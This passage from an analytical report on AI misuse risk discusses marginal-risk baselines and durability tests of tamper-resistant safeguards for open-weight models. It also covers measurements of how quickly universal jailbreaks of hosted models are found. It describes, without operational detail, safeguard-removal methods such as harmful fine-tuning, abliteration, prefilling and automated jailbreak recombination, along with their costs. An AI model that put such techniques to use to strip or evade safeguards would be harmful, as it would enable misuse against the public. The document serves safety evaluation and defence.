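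Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made marginal risk central to the debate about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought people were reaching opposite conclusions because each side had a different comparison in mind. Some researchers had shown that language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and others pointed out that the same information was already on the internet.

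Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An assessor identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences without open-weight models. The assessor then presents evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make those studies wrong, but it did mean they were insufficient to show that open-weight models increased the risk.

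The framework does not automatically favour release. The researchers found clear marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals and shared the results with non-experts. For finding software vulnerabilities, by contrast, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models. That second finding provides little evidence about current models such as GLM-5.3, which are far better at this task, so conclusions about marginal risk can evidently become outdated within a couple of years.

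The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the idea in a July 2024 report to the president. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than each of three other risks: those from similar models with private weights, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights that were already public. Most of the organisations and companies that commented on the subject agreed with a marginal approach.

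NTIA recognised two limits of this approach. Researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence for keeping a model's weights private might arrive too late. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. Several companies' policies come fairly close to allowing release for that reason.

### Comparisons with competitors

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered their competitors' models in some way. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but object to this use of it. They point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal crashes.

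Under its current framework, Google DeepMind considers, among other factors, "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" when it decides whether safeguards have reduced the residual risk of misuse to an acceptable level. It reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

That may be true, but it isn't a fact about residual risk. Suppose a new jailbreak raises the hosted model's residual risk from 5 to 60, against an inherent risk of 100. If an open-weight model with its safeguards removed already offers the same help, the marginal risk could still be close to zero. Google might reasonably decide to keep the service running, but its safeguards would be stopping only 40% of the potential harm. A reader told only that the risk was "acceptable" could not tell whether the safeguards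 were working or whether a rival model had made them irrelevant.

Meta has used a stricter test of causation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, Google and OpenAI, describes Meta's approach as a focus on "net new" outcomes, meaning those people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other advanced models. Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two companies each release a model that could guide someone through making a weapon. On a literal reading, neither model would reach the threshold even though the scenario has become possible, because an attacker without access to one could use the other.

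Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied this test in practice. A developer also has to repeat any such comparison as other models appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta no marks for evaluation frequency because Meta's framework did not specify how often it would evaluate. The "substantially contribute" wording in Meta's 2026 policy avoids the odd result, because several models can contribute substantially at once.

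OpenAI's version has more conditions. Under its 2025 framework, it may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

These conditions are hard to check. A company often has to rely mostly on a competitor's public statements, and may not be able to see all of the competitor's safeguards. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections without having determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them.

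Williams and colleagues also question whether the total risk would stay the same. It would do so only if malicious users knew about the less protected model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using two models together. The first two conditions might not hold if the model is obscure or difficult to run. The argument fails more clearly for accidental harms. If a company weakens the safeguards that protect suicidal users, more people are exposed to bad advice, and a competitor's equally bad chatbot doesn't protect them.

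Even perfect comparisons between developers could lower standards across the industry. Suppose that every developer's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests until one developer lets its own fall to 40%. A rule that only requires developers to be more protective than their worst competitor would then allow the others to fall to 41%. OpenAI's other conditions might prevent this, but they depend on OpenAI's judgment of what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

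### How small increases add up

The best-known weakness of marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It can happen even if no one makes a mistake or relaxes a standard.

Suppose that one kind of attack caused expected harm of 20 units a year in 2021, and that developers may publish a model if it adds no more than 5. Five open-weight models then come out, each a little more useful to attackers than the last.

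| Release | Harm before | Harm after | Added to the previous level | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 24 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 28 | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 32 | 36 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 36 | 40 | 4 | 20 |

Every release passes when measured against the previous level, even though the expected harm doubles, but only the first release passes when measured against 2021. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post, points out that a developer could also pass a test against the previous level by splitting one large step into several small ones.

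Real releases already form such chains. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with earlier open-weight models, and Meta then compared Code World Model with gpt-oss. Nobody is responsible for adding up the small increases in risk that developers accept, such as the one OpenAI allowed for in biology, though these comparisons don't show that risk has increased along the chain.

A commenter on the forum post offered a correction that also shows how much risk can go unreported. In the commenter's example, three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points, not a third of the total as the post had assumed. The post's author conceded the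 point. But each developer could make the same calculation about itself, and the three reported marginal risks would then add up to less than nine points, leaving about 80 points unreported.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable.

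### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline compares every model with the same moment in the past. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards. Because the baseline stays the same, small increases in risk add up across models. It also gives outsiders a standard that the company cannot change by pointing to a competitor.

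The case for a moving baseline is that it measures what the decision will change. Suppose a sixth developer in the example wants to publish a model that is exactly as useful to attackers as the fifth developer's. Against the 2021 baseline, the world with this model has 20 more units of harm, so the developer may not publish. But that harm already exists, so withholding the model would remove none of it and would deny other people the model's benefits. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed standards could handicap careful developers if others ignore them, and that companies may be unable to follow them without industry-wide rules.

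Fixed baselines also become less realistic with age. The tools and defences of 2021 are on record, unlike Jones's office without locks, but an assessor in 2026 has to imagine the world without five years of changes, some of which have nothing to do with AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2021, for example, part of the increase in risk isn't due to models.

A company can use both baselines. OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but may consider competitors when deciding how strong the safeguards need to be. It is therefore important to know which baseline a claim uses, but *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify it. The paper recommends that developers specify the baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

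Reporting both figures would be better still. For the fifth release in the example, the developer would report an increase of 4 over the previous level and 20 over 2021. The 4 is more useful for deciding whether this release makes things worse. The 20 helps in judging whether society should tolerate the trend, which is a question more for governments than for any one developer, since no developer controls the total.

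The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify each open release by comparing it with the last, which it calls a "slippery slope". Comparing an open-weight model with a poorly protected hosted one is also risky. The hosted model's provider might later fix its filters, and the open-weight model would then become the easiest source of help, even though it added almost nothing when it was released. People may also improve the open-weight model after downloading it. Tse and colleagues therefore warn that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow, and propose specifying in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

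## The view that safeguards built to survive tampering should count

An assessor who treats a published model as if it had no safeguards assumes they are cheap to remove. This is true of ordinary safety training, which usually costs less than $250 to remove. But the cost depends on how the developer built the safeguard, and several research groups have tried to raise it. If they succeeded, an assessor who still ignored the safeguards would overstate the model's risk, and developers would have little reason to use the better ones.

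People who test safes face the same problem, and they deal with it by specifying the attack a safe must withstand. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such a safe is useful even though nobody expects it to withstand a much longer attack with heavy equipment. Similarly, a developer could claim that a safeguard survives a stated kind and amount of fine-tuning, and an assessor could count it as protection against attackers who cannot do more than that. This is consistent with the auditors' rule on tested controls.

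A safeguard that can be removed for $200 deserves almost no credit, but one that is much harder to remove could in principle deserve a lot. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) leaves out attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the computing power used to train the model, because they could train their own model without safeguards. If removing a safeguard took that much computing power, publishing the weights would give attackers almost nothing they could not already get, so the safeguard would deserve nearly full credit.

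Safes differ from models in two ways that weaken the case. A burglar who needs more than 15 minutes may have to leave before the police arrive, but someone who has downloaded a model can work on it for months. Opening one safe also doesn't open any others, while people share stripped models. An assessor therefore has to measure durability against the most capable person likely to publish a stripped copy, who may not intend any harm. These differences don't matter for accidental damage. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't trying to remove the safeguard, and even a modestly durable safeguard might survive the fine-tuning.

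### Training against a simulated attacker

Most attempts at durable safeguards begin with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. Ordinary unlearning is about as easy to reverse as safety training. Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) to make it last longer. An inner loop plays the attacker and an outer loop plays the developer:

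1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the model. This method does not need to resist tampering.
2. The inner loop takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on dangerous material for 64 steps. (A step is one small update of the weights, based on a batch of examples.)
3. The outer loop measures how far the attack succeeded and works out which change to the original weights would have made it less successful.
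4. It also works out which change would best preserve performance on harmless text, and applies the two changes together.
5. The developer throws the attacked copy away and repeats the process from step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the outcome of 64 training steps may not be feasible, so the team used an approximation. They treated the attack's changes as a fixed amount added to the weights, found the correction that would have helped the attacked copy, and applied it to the original.

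In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ), D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ, D_retain).

- θ is the set of weights that the developer will publish, and attack(θ) is what those weights become after a simulated attack.
- D_TR is a collection of text on the dangerous subject. L_TR is a penalty that gets smaller as the attacked model gets worse at that text.
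- E is the average over the different attacks in the training set.
- D_retain is a collection of harmless text. L_retain adds the model's error in predicting that text to a measure of how far its internal activity has drifted from what it was before the outer loop began.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each goal matters. For biology, the team used 4 and 1.

The first half of the expression depends only on how the model behaves after an attack. This is the main difference from ordinary safety training, which rewards good behaviour in the model before any attack.

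The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues made the obvious choice of rewarding a large prediction error in the attacked model, the model learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its guesses over many possible next words. The simulated attack then eventually failed along its whole length.

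TAR was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, a benchmark of questions on hazardous subjects, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is an older unlearning method.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
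|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

The attacks undid nearly all of RMU's effect and very little of TAR's. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge scores by almost 11 points on average, a loss few developers would accept in a product. The scores after attack are also averages over many attacks, while a real attacker would keep the best result. TAR was less reliable against lighter forms of fine-tuning that train a small add-on, and against some settings unlike those in its simulated attacks.

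TAR was much less effective for refusals than for knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model a little over 60% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

### Replacing knowledge with noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to make harmful abilities harder to recover without simulating an attack. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a pattern of internal activity, or representation, that later layers use to predict what comes next. Their method trains the model until its representations of harmful text resemble random noise, so that later fine-tuning has less to build on. It minimises

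ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent.

ℓ_stability is the model's error on harmless text, and ℓ_noise is the distance between noise and the model's representations of harmful text. ℓ_ascent is the model's error on harmful text, and the minus sign means that training raises this error. The constants α and β set the strength of the last two terms. Rosati and colleagues say that raising the error alone doesn't work for long, because the model's layers can still carry the information needed to produce the harmful text.

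The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 harmful examples and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Without a defence, the average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. With representation noising, it rose to only 0.12 or 0.13. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals did not help, and scores still reached 0.74 to 0.76 after the attack. Unlike TAR, representation noising seemed to leave general ability intact. The researchers claimed protection only against harmful material similar to what they had used in the defence, and acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could still defeat it.

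### Leaving the material out of the training data

TAR and representation noising both try to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead kept the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some without documents related to biological threats.

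The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of those used in pre-training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The filtered models performed about as well as the others on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored roughly at chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. They scored somewhat higher on ordinary multiple choice, where another defence, circuit breaking, lowered scores more. Circuit breaking is a kind of unlearning that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

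Filtering's advantage was clearest under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted acquiring the filtered knowledge. The team estimates that this is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training could survive. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back at all, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. That is the best result so far for a company worried about losing a safeguard by accident.

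The ten-thousand-step attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, estimates that the attack cost around $200. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think thousands of steps might cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept the point, and add that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

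O'Brien and colleagues think data is the better barrier. An attacker needs good material to teach a model a subject it doesn't know, and the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They guess that a useful collection could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. Material on actual weapons might be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitutes. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker needs or how good it has to be. The attack in the experiment also used an existing dataset.

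Filtering may also be less vulnerable than refusal training to people sharing altered models. Many people publish models without refusals because they find refusals annoying. Far fewer have a harmless reason to collect papers on dangerous viruses, train a model on them and upload the result. Some biologists might, especially since a strict filter also removes a lot of harmless biology, but models with the filtered knowledge restored would probably appear more slowly than models without refusals.

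### When someone supplies the missing facts

A model trained on data filtered to exclude a subject can still use information about that subject when it is given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Anyone who downloads a model can connect it to a search engine, so an attacker can often supply the information that the filter removed.

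O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This seems hasty, because people who know a field are better at searching its literature than people who don't. Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large models. If they are right, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant than an unfiltered one even with a search engine, and the filter would keep some of its value.

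Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm, and it seems to suit precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Removing toxic or generally harmful text did not reliably make other researchers' models harder to tamper with, and O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this on one such family of models. A model's willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular fact, so there is nothing specific to filter out. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that one version of it was ineffective in gpt-oss. They regard hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This gap is serious, since Z.ai delayed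 GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

### Keeping a capability in a removable part

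A developer that filters dangerous knowledge out of its training data also loses that knowledge in its own products, including those sold to hospitals and vaccine researchers. It could avoid this by training one model that stores the dangerous knowledge in a separate part. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is an attempt to do this. During training, the developer blocks some of the updates so that documents on a chosen subject change only one region of the network. The developer can then delete that region from the copy it publishes and keep it in the copy it hosts.

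The published copy should then resemble a filtered model, and an assessor would have to test it in the same way. Its durability depends on how well the knowledge is confined to its region, because an attacker could build on any that spreads to the rest of the network.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models. The developer trains a model on filtered data and lets it consult a database of sensitive material only when it is working for trusted users. A filtered model can still use material it is given, which is normally a weakness but is useful here. The arrangement doesn't make a published copy of the model any safer, because other people can connect it to their own databases.

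### How durability tests mislead

The inventors of these defences mostly tested them themselves, and their results have not held up well. In 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and representation noising using the inventors' published models and only the kinds of attack the defences were said to resist. The test code for representation noising had fed the attacker's examples to the model in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated the attack five times, which alone could make the defence fail. Random variation between runs was also enough to defeat TAR. Other small changes, such as using different software for the same fine-tuning or slightly rewording the test prompt, also changed the results a great deal.

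An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current version, which cites the critique by Qi and colleagues, claims hundreds. An assessor who had relied on the early figure would have judged the safeguard to be at least several times more durable than it is.

The benchmark can also overstate or understate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model with no knowledge of biology could look moderately dangerous. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Qi and colleagues found that a model can score badly but still have knowledge that is easy to recover.

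A test that compares only the start and end of an attack also doesn't show when the safeguard failed. *TamperTest*, a newer framework, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning and summarizes its resistance in one number. For risk assessment, the full curve is more useful than that number because it shows how much protection is left at each level of attacker effort.

Casper and colleagues know of no defence that has lasted more than several hundred steps when tested by people other than its inventors, who often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They also say that longer-lasting defences tend to make the model noticeably worse at everything else.

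### Defended models in TamperBench

The largest independent comparison is TamperBench, which searches over many settings for the most damaging version of each attack. Hossain and colleagues included five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. TAR did best, lowering the worst harmfulness score from the undefended model's 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the original. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. This loss of capability might make the model less useful to attackers, but it would also affect everyone else who uses it.

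The team also applied seven defences themselves to three eight-billion-parameter models. Four barely changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks on the two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still left harmfulness at 0.70 or more. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

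TamperBench is a slightly unfair test of TAR because it measures refusals, for which TAR's inventors had claimed only a modest gain. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering.

They did find some resistance to a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the team tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. On a Llama model, the score with Booster was still 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, the tuned defences left scores of at least 0.82. A company whose training data contains a few bad examples is in roughly the same position as the weak attacker, so Booster might well deserve some credit for protecting against accidents, on the models where somebody has tested it.

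### Attacks without fine-tuning

Nearly all of this work assumes that an attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried two simpler methods: abliteration, the direct edit that suppresses refusal, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. They tested versions of TAR they had trained to protect refusals, along with SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general ability.

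On one set of harmful questions, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 13% before any attack and 85% after abliteration. With SEAM, the figures were 2% and 73%. SEAM therefore looked excellent before the attack but gave little protection against abliteration, which its designers had not planned for. TAR held up better, with harmful answers rising from 5% to 26%, although on another set of questions abliteration succeeded against it more than 60% of the time. Prefilling alone raised the rate by only a few percentage points on models of this size, but by more on smaller ones.

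These figures somewhat overstate what an attacker would achieve, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a question as answered if any version worked. Still, ten well-chosen versions achieved 85% of the full effect on average. The researchers also proposed a fix, adding simulated abliteration to the training, which reduced the success of these attacks by only 10% to 20%.

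*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes similar tests on three models, including a small one whose developers built safety into its pre-training. All three gave many more harmful answers after testers manipulated the prompt or suppressed the internal activity behind refusal. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' findings on data filtering, which can keep a model from learning about a subject but doesn't produce lasting refusal behavior.

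A claim that a safeguard "survives 5,000 steps of fine-tuning" therefore covers only one kind of attack, much as a safe's rating might cover drills but not crowbars. Even if the claim is true, it would be a mistake to record it as the safeguard's durability when an attack that takes much less effort works.

### A new proposal: gradient sealing

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) offers an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Training uses gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. Ordinary unlearning changes what the model produces but doesn't limit these gradients, so an attacker's fine-tuning can change the same weights as easily as before.

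Li and colleagues try to shrink the gradients. Many of a model's internal units pass their signal through a function that is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. When a unit's input falls on the flat part, a small change in its weights hardly alters its output, so its gradient is close to zero and training has little effect on it. Li and colleagues briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and note which units respond most. They then train the original model so that those units operate closer to the flat part when it processes such material.

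The effect is partial, so "sealing" is a rather strong word for it. In one model, the average slope at the chosen units fell by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on ordinary text.

The team tested the method on models of one to nine billion parameters. In one set of tests, they tried to stop models from learning facts about invented authors. They recorded the highest score an attacker could reach while keeping the model at least 90% as useful as before. For the smallest Llama model, sealing lowered this score from 50% to 28%, and the best older method lowered it to 31%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score was higher with sealing (86%) than without it (54%). For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was about 98% either way. Even when the team trained the defence on exactly the data the attacker later used, which developers will rarely know, the Qwen model's highest score fell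 only to 96%. Sealing did slow that attack. Halfway through, the score was 45%, compared with 91% without a defence.

Li and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on WMDP's biology questions. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, the model scored 65% without a defence, 34% with gradient sealing and 35% with RMU. But RMU had failed almost completely against the longer attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues used on a different model, so 125 gentle steps are probably too weak an attack to distinguish a durable safeguard from an ordinary one. Gradient sealing is an interesting idea, but its inventors have so far tested it only lightly.

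### Which safeguards deserve credit

The table applies the auditors' rule to these results. Under that rule, a safeguard counts only against attacks it withstood in testing.

| Safeguard | Largest model tested | Credit against | No credit against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out a body of knowledge | 6.9 billion parameters | Accidental loss; people who can fine-tune a model but lack specialist data | People with good data on the subject, or with documents that supply the missing facts |
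| TAR, for knowledge | 8 billion | Perhaps a single routine attempt of a few hundred steps | Anyone who tries several kinds of attack |
| Defences for refusals, such as Booster, SEAM and TAR | 8 billion | Accidental damage, for some models | Anyone who sets out to remove them |
| Representation noising | 13 billion | Nobody who means to remove it | Attackers who repeat or vary the attack |
| Gradient sealing | 9 billion | Nobody yet | Longer attacks, until somebody tests them |

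Filtering is the only safeguard here that deserves much credit against deliberate misuse. It should hold back the people who most need a model's help, because someone who could assemble good training data on a dangerous subject probably knows a fair amount about it already. Filtering deserves this credit in biology and perhaps in similar subjects, but it deserves less for information that a search would turn up.

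Even this credit does not carry over to the models that cause most concern. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the filtered models, which O'Brien and colleagues stopped training well before they could compete with others of the same size. Each step of fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model, which should help the defender, but a larger model may also need fewer steps or may piece together a missing subject from the rest of its training data. The forum post on tamper resistance calls the effect of model size a crux for the whole approach, and its author knew of no rigorous study of it. A developer that wants credit for filtering in a very large model would have to test that same model by attacking it, preferably with outsiders choosing the attacks. Until somebody does, an assessor should set the model's residual risk for deliberate misuse at the level of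 the altered copy.

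## How long safeguards last on hosted models

A safeguard on a hosted model only has to hold until the developer notices a failure and repairs it, rather than withstand someone who can work on the weights for months. Testers have measured how much time or money an attacker needs to break through, and the best-protected models have become much harder to break. How quickly developers notice that a safeguard has been broken matters just as much, but there is far less public evidence on it.

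### The layers on a hosted model

In June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Any difference in risk between the two comes from the safeguards and from who has access.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards on Fable 5: safety training, classifiers that check requests and answers during the conversation, and later searches for patterns of misuse. When the classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

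The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from clearly harmful to clearly benign. The hardest group to handle covers work that both authorized professionals and criminals do, such as penetration testing. Anthropic expects to block this work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Identity checks would therefore let a developer relax its filters only for some customers.

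OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, and varies it by customer. For users it has flagged as potentially high risk, it trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

Several imperfect safeguards can combine into a strong defense. If safety training and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. The actual rate can be higher because attackers design prompts to defeat both. A capable model may also be able to interpret a disguised conversation that a weaker monitoring model cannot. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes testing safeguards separately, to find the weak component, and together, to see how the whole system behaves. The combined test is the appropriate basis for a residual-risk figure.

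### How long a jailbreak takes to find

Most jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. A person can therefore use it for a project that takes many steps. The best public record of how long universal jailbreaks take to find is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced systems over two years, with its experts posing as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested.

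Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. While a universal jailbreak works, the residual risk from anyone who has it is therefore close to the inherent risk.

The time it took to find one varied widely. Xander Davies, whose team at the institute does this work, gave further figures in a talk (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

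| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| One model, on other harms and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |

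The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is real progress. The experts broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later system. The rise is weak evidence of a general trend, though, because it is based on only two systems, which the institute does not name and which may be from different companies. Differences between companies alone account for a roughly tenfold gap. Seven hours is still only one working day for an expert, although the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

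For the same reason, a single figure for how long a model's safeguards last can be misleading. If a developer found that they lasted five hours against biological misuse and applied that figure to every kind of misuse, it would be wrong by a factor of 30 for some kinds.

More recent results are better for the strongest models. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the organisation behind the Safety Gap Toolkit, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four hosted models under identical conditions. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, then estimated what an attacker using the same software would spend to find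 one.

They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every subject tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

Grok 4.5 cost less to jailbreak than Lermen and colleagues spent removing the safeguards from the open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B. Its developer still had custody of the model and could have blocked the attacks or suspended the accounts behind them. Custody lets a developer protect a model, but some developers make little use of it. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. The institute likewise attributes stronger safeguards mostly to effort and money. In a public competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models'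 general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

The $14,000 figure may overstate or understate how well safeguards hold up. It assumes a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks. An automated test that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't overturn the institute's record, in which human experts found one every time. On the other hand, a developer that monitors accounts should notice hundreds of thousands of hostile prompts. If testers use accounts that nobody suspends, their results understate the protection a real attacker would face.

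*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports the view that persistence matters. The study tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three other models voted on whether each apparent success was genuine. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked, and most successes came from attacks that kept adapting.

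The classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol probably account for much of its resistance to jailbreaks. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the model refused only 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, yet it was one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break. The comparison is loose because OpenAI and FAR.AI used different tests.

### Finding and repairing failures

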